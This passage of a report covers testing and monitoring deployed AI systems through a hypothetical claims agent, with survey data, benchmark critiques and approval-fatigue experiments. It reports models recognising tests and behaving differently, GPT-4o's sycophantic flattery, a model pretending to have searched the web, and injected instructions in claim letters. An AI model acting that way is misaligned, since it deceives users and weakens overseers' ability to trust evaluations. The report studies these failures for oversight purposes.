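|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| With the market-leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
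| With other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The share of independent hospitals testing accuracy locally had fallen from 44 to 41 per cent since 2023, while the share among hospitals in groups had risen from 66 to 76. Lack of money and staff is the obvious explanation, but the gap between customers of different software companies suggests that suppliers may also make local testing easier, for instance by building testing tools into their products. However, large hospital groups may just favour the market leader, and the survey can't separate the effect of the supplier from that of belonging to a group.

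Very few hospitals said that they never check their models. For accuracy, about 3 per cent had evaluated none of them, and another 15 per cent answered "don't know". That answer is worrying because the person responding was usually the chief information officer. Yet 97 per cent of hospitals could name somebody accountable for evaluating models.

Even the 71 per cent figure may be too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those invited took part, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a week's work to a year's. The wording also let a hospital count tests on data from its whole group, so a small rural hospital could answer yes based on a test run mostly on patients at a distant city hospital.

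### What suppliers publish

A hospital or insurer that can't test an AI system itself might hope to read the supplier's results instead. Two academic indexes track how much suppliers publish.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

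The average had been 58 the year before. Part of the fall reflects new indicators and newly added companies, but some developers had also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer published how much computing power and energy it used for training.

No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which is probably the most important gap for a buyer. If a model has seen the questions before, its score is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Many companies also gave too little detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them.

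The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which fits the idea that suppliers disclose more when customers ask. But a developer could earn a point for publishing a terrible result, and several indicators, such as water use, are unrelated to whether a claims agent refuses valid claims.

The AI Agent Index covers products closer to what a deployer buys. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the developers and didn't test the agents' behaviour. They left 135 of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent) blank because they found no public information. The share of blank entries was highest for agents sold to businesses, at 66 per cent.

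Their counts show which kinds of evidence suppliers prefer to publish:

- 25 of the 30 agents came with at least one documented compliance standard, typically for security.
- Nine had published scores for capability.
- Five had published any results of the developer's own safety tests.
- Four had a system card for the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
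- Three had documented testing by a third party.

A supplier with a blank entry may still have run tests. Suppliers often share results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and Staufer and colleagues couldn't see those results. However, they gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The index is also nearly a year old. Buyers should treat it as a reason to ask for test results, which are unlikely to be on the supplier's website.

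### A claimed error rate below 1 in 100,000

Published figures can be worse than none if buyers can't tell what they mean. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (hallucinations are incorrect or misleading outputs) of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the product patient data in real time. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

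The settlement imposed no fine. For five years, Pieces must explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, and must tell customers about known risks and limitations (The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). Alternatively, it can have an outside auditor substantiate the figures (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. It also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for how serious a hallucination is. Without one, a hospital reading "severe" couldn't have known which errors the company had left out.

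A simple calculation would have helped the hospitals judge the supplier's claim. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 error-free trials to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000. If each trial is one note and a doctor needs ten minutes to check it, that is 50,000 hours of work, so a buyer should ask how the supplier checked that many notes.

A single hospital could not confirm such a low rate of severe errors, but it could easily catch a false claim. Suppose doctors check 300 notes and find one severe error. If the advertised rate were true, a sample that size would contain a severe error only about 0.3 per cent of the time. A small local test is therefore more useful than its size suggests, because the buyer only needs to know whether the supplier's claim is badly wrong.

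In a later case, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text for general use, although the model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively. Buyers could have checked for this problem. A university might have been satisfied with a product that was nearly useless for a marketing agency. Under the FTC's final order, Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, keep that evidence, and email eligible customers about the settlement. These duties should make its advertising more honest, but they don't require anyone to test the detector on a particular customer's documents.

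### Shared evidence, a short local test and a better contract

It makes sense for the supplier to test what all its customers share and for each deployer to test what is specific to its own use. For the claims agent, the supplier would test for rare faults, errors on each type of claim, and whether the agent follows instructions hidden in letters. The insurer would test its own instructions, the agent's handling of claims on the old houses near rivers that it insures, and its reviewers.

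The insurer's part can be short. Suppose the supplier reports that 1 refusal in 200 is wrong across all its customers. The insurer's senior handlers re-decide 100 of the insurer's own refusals, at a cost of £3,000. The insurer agrees beforehand to reject the supplier's figure for its own refusals if the handlers find three or more errors. If the figure does hold for this insurer, they will find that many only about 1.4 per cent of the time. If one in ten of its refusals is wrong, they will almost certainly find at least three.

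But if the true rate is 3 in 100, three times what the insurer tolerates, the sample will contain fewer than three errors about 42 per cent of the time. The short test works well for detecting a product that doesn't suit the buyer at all, but poorly for measuring a moderate problem. An insurer worried about moderate problems has to check more cases or keep sampling every month.

Either way, the insurer needs things that only the supplier can provide, and it has the most power to get them before it signs. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, list audit clauses, warranties, incident notices and indemnities among the terms that European customers may now put to their suppliers of AI. They also warn that a vendor may withhold information to protect its intellectual property or security, or because the contract gives the customer no right to it. For the claims agent, useful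 terms would be:

| Term | What the insurer should get |
|---|---|
| Logs | A record of each decision, with the input, the version and the actions taken, in a form the insurer can keep |
| Test results | Error rates by type of claim, with definitions and sample sizes |
| Permission to test | The right to run its own tests and show the results to its regulator, auditor and other customers |
| Notice of changes | Warning before an update, and time to try it on past claims |
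| Notice of incidents | Prompt word of serious faults found at other insurers |
| Audit | A visit by the insurer's auditor, or the full report of an independent one |

A warranty or an indemnity is less useful as evidence. It gives the supplier a reason to be careful and may cover the insurer's costs, but the family with the flooded kitchen will still have waited months for its money. Contracts also often cap what a supplier owes.

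An independent rural hospital probably lacks a large customer's power to insist on most of these terms. It could buy through a group of similar hospitals that negotiates once and pools test results, which would also make up for having only 40 sepsis cases a year. Even a supplier worried about secrets has little reason to withhold the logs, since they mostly record the customer's own cases.

### How much local testing is enough

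The answer depends on how much a system's true error rate varies between deployers. Suppose a supplier has reliable results from many customers, and the insurer is a new one. The standard statistical way for the insurer to estimate its own error rate is to take a weighted average of the supplier's overall rate and the rate in its own sample. If that sample has n cases, its rate gets a weight of n/(n + k) and the supplier's rate gets the rest. Here k is roughly p(1 − p)/s², where p is the average error rate and s is the standard deviation of customers' true rates.

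Suppose the average is 2 wrong refusals in 100. If insurers typically differ from that by 2 percentage points, k is about 50, so 50 local cases deserve as much weight as the supplier's entire record. No amount of testing elsewhere can then replace the insurer's own. If insurers typically differ by only 0.2 points, k is about 4,900, and a local sample of 100 would hardly change the estimate, so the insurer could reasonably rely on the supplier and spend its money on something else.

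Nobody has published s for claims agents, but it wouldn't be hard to measure. Outside handlers could re-decide 300 refusals at each of 40 insurers that use the same agent, for about £360,000 in total. With an average error rate of 2 per cent, chance alone would spread the 40 results by about 0.8 percentage points, so a clearly wider spread would reflect real differences between insurers. Researchers could then check whether the mix of claims explains those differences. If flood claims explain most of the differences, the supplier could publish a separate error rate for floods, and each insurer would need fewer tests of its own.

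For Epic's second model, the differences between the four health systems were far larger than chance would explain. Hospitals still don't know how much of the model's benefit comes from local tuning. Organisations that have yet to replace the first model could find out with little effort. Before switching, they could run a tuned and an untuned copy of the second model on the same patients for a few months, with neither copy sending alerts, and count the sepsis cases each would have caught.

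## How long does a launch test stay true?

A hospital that ran the two copies side by side would learn how they performed in those months, on the patients it had then. Every test likewise measures performance at a particular time. The claims agent scored 96 per cent at its launch fourteen months ago, and the insurer has to decide how far it can still rely on that figure.

### What a launch test does best

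An agent that wrongly refuses a test claim harms no customer, whereas monitoring finds an error only after the agent has made it in real use. A fixed set of test claims also has agreed answers, so the insurer can run it on two rival agents, or on last year's version and this year's, and compare the scores directly. Real claims vary from month to month, so an agent may do better in June than in January only because there were fewer floods.

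Testers can also create situations that hardly ever occur. If one letter in 50,000 contains hidden instructions telling the agent to pay, the insurer will receive about one such letter a year, but its testers could write 200 in a week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, criticises ordinary launch tests but supports keeping them for rare situations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

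### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A launch score can mislead from the first day if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched the papers of six leading conferences up to 2024 for new benchmarks of language models. Twenty-nine experts then examined the 445 papers that qualified:

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
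|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Chose at least some test items because they were easy to get | 39% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give the example of "harmlessness", which people define in different ways.

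Easily available test items can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to spot. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so the examiners chose convenient numbers. A model that does well on those questions may still make mistakes with the figures on a builder's invoice. The lack of statistics also makes it harder for buyers to compare agents. On a test of 500 claims, the difference between scores of 96 and 95 per cent could easily be due to chance.

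The review has limits. When two experts examined the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and a benchmark may be sound even if its paper gave no evidence that it is. The review also covers published academic benchmarks, while the claims agent's supplier used its own test, which may be better or worse.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks agree. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank the models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning, mostly did this, but safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently.

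BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so a developer could improve the model's BBQ score just by making it better at reasoning.

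Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement between benchmarks as proof of bad design, because "bias" may cover several separate things. But a buyer still can't assume that a model that scores well on one bias benchmark would do well on another. The insurer can easily find out what its supplier's 96 per cent measured by asking for 50 of the test claims and having a senior handler read them.

### Models that recognise a test

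A realistic set of questions can still give a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

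Williams and colleagues found a starker contrast with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When asked directly, the model classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, or act on that thought. The OpenAI study therefore also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. Remarks that it was being tested appeared in 1.2 per cent of samples from one group of tests for misaligned behaviour and 26.8 per cent from another, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. These remarks also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in those tests than in conversations modelled on real use.

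A model may recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this warning even though Beam's developer found that the model mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which draws on eight experiments with 37 open models, concludes that anyone who bases a safety claim on a benchmark should state which kind of awareness they measured.

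A test can still be valid when the model recognises it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that if the tasks themselves make a model suspicious, they will do the same in real use, so the test still represents that use fairly well. The test is less representative when the suspicion comes from clues that exist only in the test.

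Williams and colleagues tried to remove those clues by using real conversations with an older model. They cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded real conversations in the same way and compared the results with their forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over four releases.

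For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 predictions (92 per cent). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were correct in 7 of 13 (54 per cent). Both percentages are imprecise because they rest on so few predictions.

The simulation was worse at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also underestimated, by a factor of 21, the rate of one fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

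The insurer can use this method at little cost by running each new version of the claims agent on last month's letters, with payments disabled, before switching to it. A claims agent probably has little reason to behave better in tests, but the method is still useful because real letters are messier than invented ones, and the insurer needs to know how the agent handles them.

### Suppliers that change the model

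The insurer can run such a test only if it knows a new version is coming. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes that suppliers hadn't disclosed. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only large, sudden shifts.

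They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model in use for fourteen months would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The rate differed a lot between suppliers. Fireworks averaged 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, which would be very unlikely if OpenAI changed its models as often as the average supplier. A buyer can therefore reasonably ask for a version that stays fixed.

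No supplier confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from a harmless hardware change, or show whether the answers got better or worse.

A follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), monitored 53 low-priced endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, recording that the supplier now sent requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept relying on test results for a model they were no longer using. The study also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per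 cent of requests to one model.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The insurer can use them to decide when to test the claims agent's decisions, but they can't replace that test.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed its checks.

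Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch the update.

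One cause was probably a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it also relied partly on such ratings, and users who enjoy flattery will rate it highly in both training and testing.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a business whose staff used ChatGPT that week had a noticeably different assistant for a few days without warning.

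The launch tests had never covered this harm, so their results had not gone out of date, and repeating the same tests every month would have given the same reassuring results. OpenAI found the fault within three days because it was monitoring real use. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the figures look good.

### Users and cases that change

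OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medicine than to someone naming a cat. The same behaviour can therefore become more dangerous even if the model doesn't change.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent ChatGPT traffic. The typical forecast was then wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. Changes in use over time may not explain the whole gap, because WildChat's users had agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access and may have asked for different things.

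They also found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did between models. OpenAI had changed its system prompts during those periods, so users weren't necessarily the reason. Whatever the cause, a rate that changes this much between releases needs to be measured again after launch.

### What practitioners told NIST about monitoring

For their report on monitoring, which NIST published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. Staff from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted what they heard and read into the six kinds of monitoring below. The examples for the claims agent are invented:

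| Kind of monitoring | What the insurer could watch | A difficulty that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Errors in a re-decided sample | Often no reliable right answers to compare with |
| Operations | Outages and delays | Logs scattered across several companies' systems |
| Human factors | How long reviewers spend on a refusal | Little research on how people and AI change each other's behaviour |
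| Security | Letters with hidden instructions | Some systems may act differently when watched |
| Compliance | Whether refusal letters meet the current rules | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether refusals cluster in certain districts | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Some obstacles affected every kind of monitoring. Practitioners had no trusted standards for what to measure or which tools to use, and no agreed plan for what to do when a monitor finds something odd. Deployers can't see inside the model, and developers often don't know how customers use it. Neither can see staff who use AI through personal accounts.

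The pace of change makes this worse, because suppliers release features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and people can't check a fast-growing system's output by hand. Companies also gain little by reporting incidents, and customers may not pay extra for monitoring. One participant complained that a field study could wait months for internal approval. Monitoring also takes money, computing power and experts, all of which are scarce.

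The report collects opinions, so it can't show how common each obstacle is or which does the most harm. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and the reverse was true of security. Researchers may be neglecting human factors that worry the people who run these systems.

### How many checked claims reveal a doubling of errors

Suppose the claims agent normally gets 1 decision in 100 wrong, and the insurer wants to notice if that rises to 2 in 100. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5 per cent test) and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise (80 per cent power). If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of decisions its handlers must check is roughly

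n = (1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The constants come from the standard normal curve, where 5 per cent of values lie above 1.645 and 20 per cent above 0.842. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is 792, or about 800 claims. Handlers who re-decide 200 randomly chosen claims a week would need four weeks.

| Error rate rises from 1% to | Decisions to check | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
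| 5% | About 75 | Under half a week |
| 2% | About 800 | Four weeks |
| 1.5% | About 2,800 | Fourteen weeks |
| 1.2% | About 16,000 | A year and a half |

The insurer could raise the alarm when it finds 13 or more errors in a round of 800 checks. It would then raise the alarm about 81 per cent of the time if the error rate had doubled, and about 6 per cent of the time if nothing had changed. Over thirteen rounds a year, it would have a better than even chance of at least one false alarm, so an alarm should lead to more checking before anyone switches the agent off.

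The agent decides about 3,700 claims in four weeks, so if its error rate doubles, customers receive some 37 extra wrong decisions before the alarm. Checking enough refusals takes even longer, because the agent refuses only 400 claims a month. Even if handlers checked every one, they would need two months to reach 800.

The insurer can get a faster warning by counting refusals, which needs no handlers. If the agent usually refuses about 90 claims a week and then refuses 130, the increase is very unlikely to be chance. But a flood might explain it, and the count could stay steady while refusals shift to the wrong customers, so the count only helps the insurer decide when to look more closely.

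### When to test again

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the monitoring study, lists the right frequency of monitoring among the open questions, and practitioners haven't agreed on what should trigger a new test either. For the claims agent, these events seem sensible:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or signs of an unannounced one | The agent's decisions on several hundred past claims |
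| New tool or permission | Whether testers can get the agent past its payment limit or the review step |
| New group of customers or type of claim | A fresh sample from that group alone |
| Serious error or upheld complaint | Past decisions of the same kind |

The insurer could write these events next to the launch result as conditions under which it lapses, as some auditors propose for their findings.

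Testing a new version needn't be expensive. The insurer can run the old and new versions on the same 500 past claims and have handlers read only the claims where the versions disagree. If there are 12, reading them takes six hours and costs £360. The insurer should also run the old version twice, because an agent can give different answers to the same letter, which may explain some of the 12 differences.

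Retesting after each event will miss slow changes that aren't tied to any event. For example, customers may gradually learn to write their letters with AI. The weekly sample is meant to catch these changes. An insurer that can't manage 200 checks a week could do 50, but it would then take four months to notice a doubling.

### What monitoring costs

Two hundred checks a week at £30 each cost more than £300,000 a year. Even cheap monitoring can be too expensive to keep up. DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The best approach is to monitor free or nearly free signals all the time, such as refusal counts and the hourly letter "x", and pay for handlers mainly when one of those signals changes. The insurer also needs a small random sample, since some faults won't show up in any cheap signal.

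Privacy is a harder problem for suppliers than for the insurer. Claims handlers are already allowed to read customers' letters, but a supplier that reads them to monitor its product may learn about a customer's illness or debts. To limit this, Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details, used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and published only totals. They also left out business accounts, which protects business customers but means the forecasts don't describe how businesses use the model. An insurer therefore can't rely on such a study to monitor its agent.

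Real claims, unlike launch-test cases, often have no known right answer, only the agent's decision and perhaps a handler's opinion. If two senior handlers disagree on 3 claims in 100, their checks can't reliably distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 2. The insurer could have a third handler settle the disagreements, and later compare the results with complaints that the ombudsman upholds. Complaints alone would be a poor guide, because many people who are wrongly refused never complain. A second AI model could grade every decision cheaply, as automatic monitors of agents do, but it might misread the same clause as the agent.

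Usage data and A/B tests may not show whether a system serves its users, though some companies would say they already monitor their systems this way. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, speed and completed tasks show whether a system serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. The GPT-4o update supports this argument, since the people in the A/B test liked a model that was bad for some of them.

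### How to measure the decay of launch results

Nobody has published how long it typically takes for a system's real error rate to move outside the margin that its launch test implied. Forty insurers that use the same claims agent could measure this together if each had outside handlers re-decide 50 random decisions a month. The 2,000 monthly checks would cost £60,000 in total and would be enough to detect a rise in the average error rate from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

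The insurers would also record the date of every new version, tool and customer group, and the supplier would rerun its launch test each month on the current version. If errors rose while the launch score stayed the same, the test would be missing something about real claims. If errors rose and the score fell, the model would be the likely cause.

The dates matter because they would show what kind of retesting is worth paying for. If error rates jump after updates and stay flat in between, insurers could test after each update and save most of the cost of weekly samples. If the rates creep up between updates, insurers need the weekly samples. Williams and colleagues already have misbehaviour rates for different weeks of each model's use, so OpenAI could publish them now alongside the dates of the system-prompt changes. Outsiders could then see whether the rates moved on those dates.

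## Can oversight keep pace with more autonomous systems?

Checking 200 decisions a week may be enough to oversee one claims agent. But the insurer is likely to buy more agents, and newer ones will probably do more without human approval. Human oversight means that people can understand, approve, correct and stop what an AI system does. A person can do that for only a limited number of actions a day, and the number of actions these systems take keeps growing.

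### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. For AI agents it adopts a newer scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define each level by the user's role. Applied to the claims agent, it looks like this:

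| Level | User's role | What the claims agent does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises a letter when a handler asks | Everything, including deciding the claim |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work on a claim with the handler | Change the plan, or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | Runs the claim and asks the handler's opinion on the way | Pause the agent and request changes |
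| 4 | Approver | Decides alone, but stops for a sign-off or a problem it can't solve | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | Decides and pays without asking | Read the logs, or switch the agent off |

One agent can be at different levels for different actions. The insurer's agent is at level four for refusals if a reviewer has to approve them, and at level five for small payments if it makes them without approval.

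Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and from its "agency", their term for roughly what its tools allow it to do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency. The insurer can therefore reduce risk by having people approve more of the agent's actions or by giving it fewer tools.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, and the certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed. Such a certificate could show that the claims agent asks for approval before refusing a claim, but not whether the reviewer reads the file. They also worry about this, noting that a level-four agent is about as dangerous as a level-five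 agent if it needs only a simple approval to take a risky action.

### How much companies already delegate

In the December 2026 survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 41 per cent of the 1,754 leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. EconoTimes reports that agents could start financial transactions at 21 per cent of organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19 per cent. Since only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, at least 35 per cent allowed material decisions without that coverage. The gap is not necessarily as serious as it sounds, because some of these organisations may have excellent controls on the few agents that make those decisions and none on agents that do minor tasks, such as booking meeting rooms.

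The 6 per cent were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval (54 per cent, against 33 per cent of the others). Good controls may justify giving agents this autonomy, but the autonomy could also offset some of the safety that the controls provide.

A survey for the IT consultancy Avanade asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million about five kinds of AI. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, for each kind, between 54 and 59 per cent said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The figure was highest for chatbots and virtual agents. The 56 per cent for robotic process automation is little cause for concern, because companies buy such software to repeat fixed steps unattended. The percentages were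 similar for all five kinds, which suggests that some respondents were reporting a general impression.

Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25 per cent said they had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Among all respondents, 87 per cent wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

### Reviewing 20,000 actions a day

Suppose the insurer's agents together take 20,000 actions a day, counting every file opened, letter sent and payment made. At 30 seconds each, approving them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours a day. If only 2 per cent of the actions are consequential, such as refusing a claim or making a large payment, one person could approve those 400 in a little over three hours.

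The right percentage depends on what counts as consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

| What people review | Actions a day | At 30 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20,000 | 167 hours | 1,667 hours |
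| The consequential 2% | 400 | 3.3 hours | 33 hours |
| An irreversible 0.8% | 160 | 1.3 hours | 13 hours |

The last column is probably closer to what a real review needs. The tired employee spent half a minute on each refusal, and senior handlers take half an hour to decide one from scratch. Spending even five minutes on each of the consequential 2 per cent would keep four people busy full time.

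Someone also has to pick out the 2 per cent. If the selection rules miss one consequential action in twenty, 20 a day go unreviewed. Reviewing only irreversible actions would be a poor rule, because it would let refusals through, and a refusal can do harm long before anyone reverses it.

### What people approve

The most detailed figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

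Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

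Together, the automated check and the testers would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, hardly more than the check alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers were working in a test environment with nothing at stake, so people guarding their employer's database might do better. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. It did examine real work, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the difference was in the same direction as in the test.

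Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

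The kind of request seems to matter as well. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single step. Many who rejected a plan presumably just wanted something different and hadn't spotted a danger. Still, a plan gives a person something to judge, which a request to run one command often doesn't. The insurer should probably show its reviewers a whole claim with the proposed decision instead of asking them to approve each step.

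### Keeping people at the important points

Singapore's government published one of the first guides to these choices. Its ministry for digital development launched the guide at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The country's media and technology regulator revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The guide, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

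IMDA also wants organisations to check the approvers, for instance by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Organisations could then spot an approver who agrees to every refusal within three seconds.

One of the framework's examples is Dayos, an automation company whose agent handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

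| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with regular audits of a selection |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

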